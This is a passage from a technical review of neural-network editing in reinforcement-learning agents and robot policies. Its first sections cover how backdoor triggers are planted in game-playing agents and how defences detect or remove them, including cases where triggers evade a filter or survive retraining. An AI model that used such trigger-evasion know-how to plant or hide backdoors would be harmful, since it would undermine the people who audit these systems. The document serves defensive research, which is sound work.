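where $f_i$ is the unit's activation and TAC stands for trigger-activated change. This is the same comparison that produced the cheese vector, averaged over many inputs. Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation*, approximate it without the trigger. For each class, they compute the smallest single change to the last hidden layer that would push every clean image into that class. The attacker's chosen class stands out because it needs an unusually small change. They then fine-tune the network to classify images correctly even with that change added.

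They tested six kinds of backdoor on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. The attacks' average success rate fell from 99.7% to 2.4%, and accuracy fell from 93.7% to 92.2%. The 2018 method left the average success rate at 19.6%, mainly because it failed completely on one of the six backdoors.

Iwahana and colleagues also used their estimate to choose units to prune, but fine-tuning worked better. Two fine-tuning methods that don't try to identify the units involved left only 2.0% and 1.1% on the same photographs, so a defender can remove a backdoor without locating it.

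### Filtering the observation

For agents that play games, Bharti, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Defense against Backdoor Policies in Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the defender can't afford any retraining. Their defence leaves the network's weights alone and edits what the network receives. From clean play, they estimate the main directions $u_1, \dots, u_d$ in which observations vary. They then replace each observation $s$ with its projection onto those directions:

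$$s' = \sum_{i=1}^{d} (u_i \cdot s)\, u_i .$$

The CoinRun edit removed one direction from a layer's channels and kept the rest, whereas this filter works on the observation and keeps only the directions that matter in clean play. For example, if a corner of the screen in the Atari game Breakout is always black in clean play, none of the retained directions involves those pixels, so the filter erases a white patch there.

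Bharti and colleagues prove that, given enough clean play, the filtered agent scores within $\epsilon$ of the best possible score even when the trigger is present. The amount needed is proportional to $D / ((1-\gamma)^4 \epsilon^2)$, where $D$ is the number of dimensions of the observation. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the factor $1/(1-\gamma)^4$ is 100 million, so the proof guarantees little with the tens of thousands of samples that people use in practice.

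The proof also assumes that the trigger lies outside the retained directions. In *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space*, Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis (2024) tested a missing tile in the Breakout wall as a trigger. Tiles disappear in every normal game, so the filter has to preserve that kind of variation, and it let the trigger through. The filter did not improve the agent's score when the trigger was present, and changing the number of retained directions made little difference.

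*ORAN-DEFEND* (2026) applies the same idea to agents that control radio networks and states the assumption explicitly. It reports 100% recovery with as few as eight clean observations, but for triggers that satisfy the assumption, so the result doesn't resolve the problem of the missing tile.

### Reconstructing the trigger and retraining

Chen, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *BIRD*, change the network itself, and they begin by trying to reconstruct the trigger. Tampered training has taught the agent to expect a high reward when the trigger is present. They therefore search for a change $\Delta$ to the observation that maximises the agent's own estimate of its future reward:

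$$\max_\Delta \; \mathbb{E}_s \sum_a \pi(a \mid s + \Delta)\, Q(s + \Delta, a).$$

Here $Q(s, a)$ estimates the discounted reward that will follow action $a$. Penalties in the full objective favour small, compact changes. The CoinRun researchers also used the value function in their search, but they relied on it being roughly right about buzzsaws, whereas this search works because the estimate is wrong about the trigger.

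The agent then plays the game with the reconstructed trigger in every frame. If its real score drops by at least 90% of the largest difference possible in that game, the method classifies the agent as backdoored.

Chen and colleagues found that retraining the agent with the reconstructed trigger on the screen stopped it from reacting to the reconstruction, but it could still react to the real trigger, and its normal play often got worse. BIRD therefore also resets some of the network's units during fine-tuning, on the theory that the real and reconstructed triggers act through many of the same units. Extra terms in the training objective protect the agent's normal score.

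In *PolicyCleanse* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2022), the agents are simulated ants or humanoids that compete in pairs, and the trigger is a sequence of movements by the opponent rather than an object. The defence trains a second agent to find movements that make the first one fail. It then works out better actions for those episodes and retrains the first agent to imitate a mixture of corrected and normal play. Guo and colleagues report a win rate at least 3% higher than after an earlier fine-tuning method. This comparison doesn't measure how much of the triggered behaviour remained, or how much the retraining harmed play against ordinary opponents.

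### How much of the response is left?

*BehaviorGuard* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) compared several defences on backdoored Atari agents, including SHINE, a 2024 method that also reconstructs the trigger and fine-tunes the network. Each cell gives the average score without the trigger, then with it.

| Defence | Breakout | Space Invaders | Seaquest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 445 / 33 | 722 / 114 | 1,663 / 141 |
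| Further training only | 435 / 309 | 762 / 752 | – |
| Projection of observations | 212 / 221 | 282 / 429 | 902 / 825 |
| BIRD | 478 / 404 | 626 / 653 | 1,684 / 1,631 |
| SHINE | 506 / 571 | 880 / 952 | – |
| BehaviorGuard | 465 / 518 | 775 / 783 | 1,673 / 1,656 |

Let $C$ and $T$ be the undefended agent's scores without and with the trigger, and $C'$ and $T'$ the same scores after the defence. The share of the trigger's effect that remains is

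$$\frac{C' - T'}{C - T},$$

and the loss of normal performance is $1 - C'/C$. For BIRD in Breakout, the remaining share is $(478 - 404)/(445 - 33)$, or 18%, with no loss of normal performance. In Seaquest, about 4% remains. In Space Invaders, the trigger no longer lowers the score, but normal performance is down by 13%. The hand-made buzzsaw edit, by comparison, got only 39% of the way to full blindness (though BIRD was free to change many more weights).

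With the projection, by contrast, the trigger has almost no harmful effect left in any of the three games, but the agent loses between 46% and 61% of its normal score. Nearly all of the shortfall in the scores with the trigger is a side effect of the projection, so someone who looked only at those scores would wrongly conclude that the backdoor was still half active.

This is hard to reconcile with the test by Vyas and colleagues, in which the same defence removed a simple patch trigger from Breakout and the agent then scored above its clean baseline. The amount of clean play used might explain the difference. In their timing comparison, Yu and colleagues used ten episodes of at most 2,000 steps for the projection, or at most 20,000 frames, while Vyas and colleagues used up to 32,768 samples. A filter based on too few frames could discard details that the agent needs. The two groups may also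 have kept different numbers of directions.

BehaviorGuard blocks some of the planted response's effects without editing the network, so the response itself remains. It compares the agent's action probabilities with their usual range in clean play. After five unusual steps in a row, it starts replacing the agent's action, with probability one half, by the most common action at that time step in clean play. *Plan2Cleanse* (2026) and *PolicyGuard* (2026) also propose defences that work at test time. Yu and colleagues compared their own method with its competitors, so an independent test would be useful.

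### Telling a trigger from a goal

Vyas and colleagues also looked for the backdoor inside a network. They used a small grid world in which the agent must find a gap in a wall of lava to reach a goal square. The trigger was a cross of lava squares, and the backdoored agent walked into the lava when the cross appeared. On 1,000 levels without the trigger, this agent and a normal one each succeeded about 95% of the time.

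The researchers recorded the activations of 256 units in the policy network when either the goal or the trigger was in view. Many units had clearly different activations for the two. They then built a detector using only clean episodes. It has a normal range for each unit, which excludes the lowest and highest 2% of activations, and it raises an alarm if too many units are outside their range. The best version detected 92% of the episodes with a trigger and gave false alarms in 3% of those without.

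That false-alarm rate matters if triggers are rare. With one trigger in every 1,000 episodes, the detector would raise about 30 false alarms for each real one. It also doesn't remove the planted response, though a system could hand control to a person when the detector raises an alarm.

It's less clear that the detector is detecting a backdoor. A lava cross and a goal square look different, so we would expect them to produce different activations in any agent. And since the cross is absent from clean episodes, the detector might respond to any unfamiliar arrangement. Showing the same crosses to the normal agent would test this. If its activations fell outside their usual ranges just as often, the detector would be responding to the unfamiliar arrangement rather than to a backdoor.

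### What retraining conceals

As with retraining an agent on harmless buzzsaws, we can't tell from the scores after fine-tuning whether the network has lost its trigger detector or only the link from the detector to the harmful action. Fine-tuning can also change the agent in ways unrelated to the backdoor. It evidently did so with SHINE's Breakout agent, whose score without the trigger rose from 445 before the defence to 506 after it.

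Measuring each step separately recovers some of this information. In the digit network, the trigger still worked 44% of the time after fine-tuning alone, 13% after pruning alone, and 2% after both. We can infer that the deleted channels carried much of the response, but not which ones.

A known trigger would allow a much more precise experiment. A researcher could measure how much the trigger changes each unit's activation before and after retraining. If units in the early layers still responded as strongly as before, the network would still be detecting the trigger, and retraining would have changed only how later layers use that information. The researcher could also ablate the most responsive units in the original backdoored agent one at a time, without further training, and measure the remaining response to the trigger and the side effects on the same frames.

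Successfully removing a planted response wouldn't guarantee success with buzzsaws. Normal play never requires a reaction to the attacker's trigger, so a network can lose that reaction without losing any skill. The network learned to react to buzzsaws as part of learning the game, and the units involved may also help it handle platforms or judge jumps.

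## Do the findings hold for other kinds of agent?

Researchers have also disabled parts of the networks in agents that balance poles, play Pong, push boxes around a warehouse and control robot arms. The earliest of these experiments removed groups of units without first working out what the units responded to.

### Removing units without naming them first

Lillian and colleagues trained their wire-loop controller five times from scratch. In each of the five networks, they zeroed ten groups of neurons, one group at a time, and recorded the movements the damaged network produced for 24 images. They then sorted the 50 removals by similarity into six clusters. Every cluster included groups from at least four of the five networks, so they concluded that training produces regions with the same functions each time.

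This overlap is weak evidence. The average cluster has about eight members, and eight groups drawn at random from the 50 would come from 4.3 of the five networks on average. The layer is also fully connected, so the order of its neurons is arbitrary and there is no reason to expect neighbouring neurons to do the same job. The finding that no single removal eliminated a movement is more useful, since it suggests redundancy. But these outputs were for still images, so we don't know which of the damaged controllers would have touched the wire.

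Meyes, Schneider and Meisen (2020), in *How Do You Act?*, trained an agent on each of three simulated control tasks, using policy networks with 400 units in the first hidden layer and 300 in the second. They set a block of neighbouring units to zero for an entire episode, recorded the total reward, then moved the block along by ten units and repeated the test. The table shows the results for blocks covering 30% of a layer.

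| Task | First layer | Second layer |
|---|---|---|
| Swing a pole upright on a moving cart | Most removals lowered the reward | All removals lowered it a lot |
| Balance a pole on a moving cart | No effect | Nearly all removals lowered it a lot |
| Swing a pendulum upright, no cart | Most removals lowered the reward | Few removals lowered it a lot, and many had no effect or raised it |

Damage to the first layer worsened the performance of the two agents that had to swing something up, and damage to the second worsened the performance of the two that had to control a cart. Meyes and colleagues suggest that the first layer holds the skill of swinging up and the second holds the skill of controlling the cart.

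However, this inference is based on comparing three separately trained agents, none of which lost one skill and kept another. The balancing agent kept working with half of its first layer removed, but this could just mean that balancing is easy and needs few of the 400 units. A direct test would be to damage the first layer of the agent that swings up a pole on a cart, then start some episodes with the pole already upright. If that layer holds only the skill of swinging up, the agent should still balance the pole.

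Removing large blocks is also a poor way to separate skills. Suppose a skill depends on ten units scattered through a layer. Removing a random 30% of the layer misses all ten with probability $0.7^{10}$, or about 3%, so nearly every removal would damage nearly every such skill. With 5% of the layer, the probability is $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%. Meyes and colleagues also tried blocks of 5%, or 20 units. In the agent that swings up a pole on a cart, removing units 100 to 119 or 270 to 289 made the agent fail, while removing most other blocks of that size made little difference.

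A blind removal like this doesn't depend on an attribution method or on someone's label for a feature, so it can find units that a search through the value function would miss. It also shows how much damage an arbitrary removal does. But unlike the buzzsaw edit, it doesn't test a claim about what the units do, because nobody made a prediction about units 100 to 119. The agent evidently needs them, but it may have lost the angle of the pole, the speed of the cart, or a constant signal that later units used.

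### Pong through a handful of units

Blind removals can also be so thorough that their result is almost certain in advance. In *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Norton (2026) trained Atari agents with PPO but left their convolutional layers at their random starting values. Training changed only the later layers, the first of which takes 3,136 inputs and has 64 units. Norton counts a unit as active if its average activation is above 0.01.

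In a fully predictable version of Pong, these agents used only 1 to 3 of the 64 units, while agents that could train all their layers used 58 or more. The number of active units was higher in more complicated games, with 19 to 26 in Breakout and 42 in Space Invaders. It also rose in Pong, to 5, 7 and 11 in three agents, when the game sometimes repeated the agent's previous action instead of carrying out the new one.

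Norton interprets the number of active units as a rough measure of how many independent things the agent must track. Pong takes about five numbers to describe, mainly the positions and velocities of the ball and paddles. But the lowest counts may have another cause, because an agent in a fully predictable game can rely partly on a memorised sequence of moves and then needs less information from the screen.

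When Norton zeroed the active units, every Pong agent in the main comparison lost 21–0, which he treats as equivalent to random play. But this result is nearly guaranteed, because with those units at zero, almost nothing about the image reaches the later layers, and the agent acts much the same whatever is on the screen. The agents with all layers trained also lost 21–0, and for them zeroing the active units meant zeroing all 64 units.

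Norton also did the reverse, zeroing the inactive units and keeping the active ones, and the scores hardly changed. This result is more informative because it shows that the few active units are enough to play the game. One exception was Freeway, where zeroing the active units had no effect on some agents. In that game, an agent that always moves up gets about 65% of the best score without looking at the screen.

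A layer this narrow is poorly suited to a selective edit. If three units carry all the agent's information about the ball and both paddles, each unit probably carries information about more than one object. Projecting out a direction, as in the buzzsaw edit, would remove one of three dimensions instead of one of 32. In one agent with three active units, Norton separates the units that distinguish between actions from those that encode the value, which divides them by what they compute rather than by what is on the screen.

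Editing before the narrow layer doesn't help much. The convolutional layers are random, so training can't have formed an object detector there. A researcher could still compare a frame with and without the opponent's paddle and subtract the whole difference from the 3,136 numbers, but this would be the same as not drawing the paddle. A network with few active units is therefore compact but not necessarily easy to edit.

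### A Sokoban agent that stores its plan

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that carries information from one step to the next, unlike the CoinRun and maze agents. It was trained by reinforcement learning to play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares but can't pull them, so a wrong push can make a level unsolvable.

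The network has three recurrent layers with 32 channels each, and it runs through them three times before every move. The researchers inspected all 96 channels and called 59 of them *path channels*, each associated with one or more directions of movement. In a "box down" channel, for example, a high activation at a square means a box on that square will later move down. A row of such squares forms a planned route. Eight other channels mark the positions of objects, mostly the targets.

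To test these labels, the researchers erased what a set of channels had stored from the previous step and let the network recompute them from the observation and the remaining channels. Erasing the path channels lowered the share of solved levels by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%. The number of channels doesn't explain the gap, because erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels still lowered the share by 41.3%.

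The edit removed only memory, and detecting objects in Sokoban requires very little memory. The screen shows every box and target at every step, so the network can immediately refill a channel that marks targets, but a plan takes several steps to build. This result therefore doesn't show that the agent needs its plan more than it needs to detect boxes and targets.

The researchers also tried to change the agent's next action on 10,000 moves by rewriting the plan in its path channels. This worked 86% of the time with the channels for box movements, but only 53% with the channels for the agent's own movements, which matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box. Changing four other channels, which spread the next action over the whole grid, worked 99.7% of the time.

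The edit most similar to making an agent ignore an object involves walls. The network builds a plan by extending routes square by square, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. When a route runs into a wall, the activation there becomes negative. The negative value spreads back along the route and erases it, so another route can replace it. In one level, the researchers forced the activations at the wall to be positive. The network then kept a route through the wall and failed to find the correct one.

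They repeated this edit in situations from 512 levels where part of a route was about to disappear. The route survived in 85% of cases in the channels for moves more than about ten steps ahead, and in 49% in the channels for earlier moves. The second figure is lower partly because negative values in those channels have other uses, such as determining which of two competing routes the agent takes first.

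The edit produced a kind of blindness: the wall was still on the screen, but the agent planned its route as if it were absent. The edit changed only the path channels, so the rest of the network still received the picture with the wall in it. Researchers can separate an object from its effect on the plan in Sokoban because they know which channels hold the plan, whereas in the maze agent it was hard to tell whether an edit had removed the perception of the cheese or the tendency to approach it.

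Losing a plan should also affect an agent differently from losing a perception. An agent that has lost its plan can work it out again from the picture, but one that can't detect a target will never plan a route to it, even with more time. Extra time does help the network, since showing it the first frame ten times before it moves raises its solve rate by 4.7%. A researcher could test the difference by erasing the path channels once, giving the agent a few extra steps, and checking whether it recovers. Holding the target channels at zero during the same extra steps should prevent a recovery.

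The network has 20 channels for box movements, with three to six for each direction. Taufeeque and colleagues give two reasons for this redundancy. Each of the network's convolutions moves information only one square, so similar channels in successive layers let a plan spread faster. Separate channels for early and late moves also let the network store two pushes in different directions over the same square. Removing a single "box down" channel might therefore affect only distant moves, or only slow planning. The researchers found the same kinds of channel in four other networks that they trained separately.

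### Robot policies that follow instructions

A *vision-language-action* policy receives camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the soup can in the basket", and outputs the movements of a robot arm. Most of these policies, including those in the ablation studies here, learned by imitating demonstrations and not from reward, so results on them are only indirect evidence about reinforcement-learning agents.

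Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, trained sparse autoencoders on five such policies and zeroed single features while the policies worked on simulated tasks. To find a feature for a concept such as "bowl" or "open", they gave each feature the score

$$\text{score}_f = d_f \times \text{freq}_f .$$

Here $d_f$ is the difference between the feature's average activation in episodes with and without the concept, divided by its standard deviation, and $\text{freq}_f$ is the fraction of samples in which the feature is active. They then recorded how removing the feature changed the success rate on each task. The table summarises about 15,000 concept-task pairs.

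| Policy | Parameters | Success rate before ablation | Ablations with no effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 450 million | 67% | 28% |
| X-VLA | 0.9 billion | 95% | 82% |
| π0.5 | 3 billion | 90% | 54% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 3 billion | 84% | 59% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 7 billion | 95% | 92% |

Grant and colleagues take the many ablations that had no effect as a sign that several features carry each concept. That is plausible, but if "no effect" means exactly the same success rate, chance probably affects these percentages too. Suppose a policy runs ten episodes before a harmless edit and ten after it. If it normally succeeds in 70% of episodes, the two success counts will match only 19% of the time. If it normally succeeds in 98%, they will match 70% of the time. SmolVLA has the lowest success rate and also the fewest ablations without effect. On one group of tasks, every ablation of SmolVLA counted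 as having an effect, yet its success rate fell by an average of only 3.9 percentage points.

The severe failures are harder to dismiss. In most layers of the part of π0.5 that generates movements, at least 40% of the ablations lowered the success rate by 50 percentage points or more. The corresponding part of GR00T was similarly fragile. In almost every layer of the other three policies, fewer than 10% of ablations did this much damage. But GR00T's success rate fell by an average of only 5 to 10 points across all its layers, so its fragility must be concentrated in some of them.

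### Did the robots lose a concept or their coordination?

None of these figures measures specificity. Ablating a feature labelled "bowl" might ruin a task because the policy can no longer find the bowl, or because it can no longer control the arm. Telling these apart would require comparing the damage on tasks with and without a bowl. In their main results, Grant and colleagues report the change in success, not the share of ablations that affected only the intended concept. They warn that some of their features represent general movements and have no clear meaning.

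One comparison suggests that the features that best identify a concept may not be the ones the policy needs. When π0.5 was tested on picking up different objects, removing features with a high concept score left the success rate at 93%. Removing features chosen for their correlation with the arm's movements lowered it by 14 points.

Grant and colleagues also found that, for each of several concepts, the top feature perfectly separated the tasks that use the concept from those that don't. Chance could explain this, because there were only ten tasks and thousands of features to choose from. For example, two of the tasks involve opening something. A feature that ranked the ten tasks at random would put those two first one time in 45, so many of the features would do so by luck.

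The failures mostly don't look like the result of not detecting an object. An arm that simply failed to detect a bowl should still move smoothly, though perhaps to the wrong place. In SmolVLA and X-VLA, the robot either completed the task or stopped after reaching part of the way. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) describes several failures after the removal of a single feature. In an OpenVLA policy, some edits made the arm aim badly or close its gripper at the wrong moment, and one made the arm swing much more widely when it was supposed to turn on a stove. In π0.5, a policy that normally put a bowl on a plate in 97 steps became unstable and ran out of time at 220.

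Almost any strong disturbance can cause poor coordination. As a control in another experiment, Grant and colleagues replaced activations in two layers of π0.5 with random vectors of the same size. The success rate fell from 95% to 30% on one set of tasks and from 92% to zero on another. That disturbance was much larger than removing one feature, but it shows that a failed task is weak evidence of what an edit removed.

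The timing of an edit also matters. In GR00T, zeroing features only in the early part of an episode lowered the success rate by 29.7 points, almost as much as zeroing them throughout (30.5 points). Zeroing them only in the middle or only at the end lowered it by about 14 points. Grant and colleagues conclude that the policy is most sensitive while it is starting a movement. A policy trained on successful demonstrations may also have had little practice recovering from a bad start.

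Their experiments on a real robot arm suggest another reason why the response to an object can be hard to remove. They recorded activations from two late layers of π0.5 while the arm picked up an object, then moved the object by 10 to 15 cm and replayed the activations. In all 50 trials, the arm went to the object's old position, whereas without the replay it went to the new one. The policy as a whole can therefore follow an object, but these late layers seem to represent a target position. Editing them would affect the robot's response to a place, much as zeroing part of the map did in the Heist agent.

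### Size, memory, training signal and number of goals

The edited agents differ in several ways at once, so it is hard to say why some edits were selective and others weren't. Size alone doesn't explain it. The Pong agents have fewer than 300,000 parameters and the robot policies have up to 7 billion, yet there seems to be no clean way to remove the response to a single object from either. Among the robot policies, the largest tolerated ablations best, but two policies of equal size were more fragile than one with a third as many parameters as either. Grant and colleagues found that a network's width didn't predict its sensitivity either.

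In an agent without memory, a permanent edit affects every frame in the same way, and a temporary edit has no effect on the network once it stops. The Sokoban agent has memory, so erasing a plan at a single step can have effects that last several steps, and the agent may then repair the damage. A buzzsaw edit in an agent with memory would have to remove any stored record of the buzzsaw as well as its detection in the current frame.

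The training signal affects the search, because a policy that only imitates demonstrations usually has no value function to search with. Grant and colleagues therefore had to compare episodes with and without a concept. The training signal also affects the failures, because a reward-trained agent has practised in the situations that its own mistakes lead to. Recent edits to reward-trained agents include the changes to Sokoban walls and DuPlessie's removal of single autoencoder features in Ms. Pacman, but neither provides a count of failures by object to compare with the CoinRun results.

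The number of goals may matter less than whether their order, locations or combinations vary during training. In Heist, the blue key was always the first target. The robot demonstrations, according to Grant and colleagues, paired each object with its usual location. In both cases, the network could succeed without representing the object separately from its order or location. CoinRun varied the locations and combinations of buzzsaws and enemies from level to level, and its agent had features that researchers could remove separately. Grant and colleagues predict that more varied demonstrations would weaken the link to fixed positions. In their tests, changing only the number of demonstrations, by a factor of ten, made no difference.

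A researcher could vary these factors one at a time. For example, they could record the original CoinRun agent's frames and actions and train an identical network to imitate them. The new network would be the same size, play the same game and also lack memory, but it would never have received a reward. The researcher could then find its buzzsaw direction with paired images, remove it, and sort the failures by cause to see how much the training signal matters. For a fair comparison, they would have to find the original agent's buzzsaw direction in the same way.
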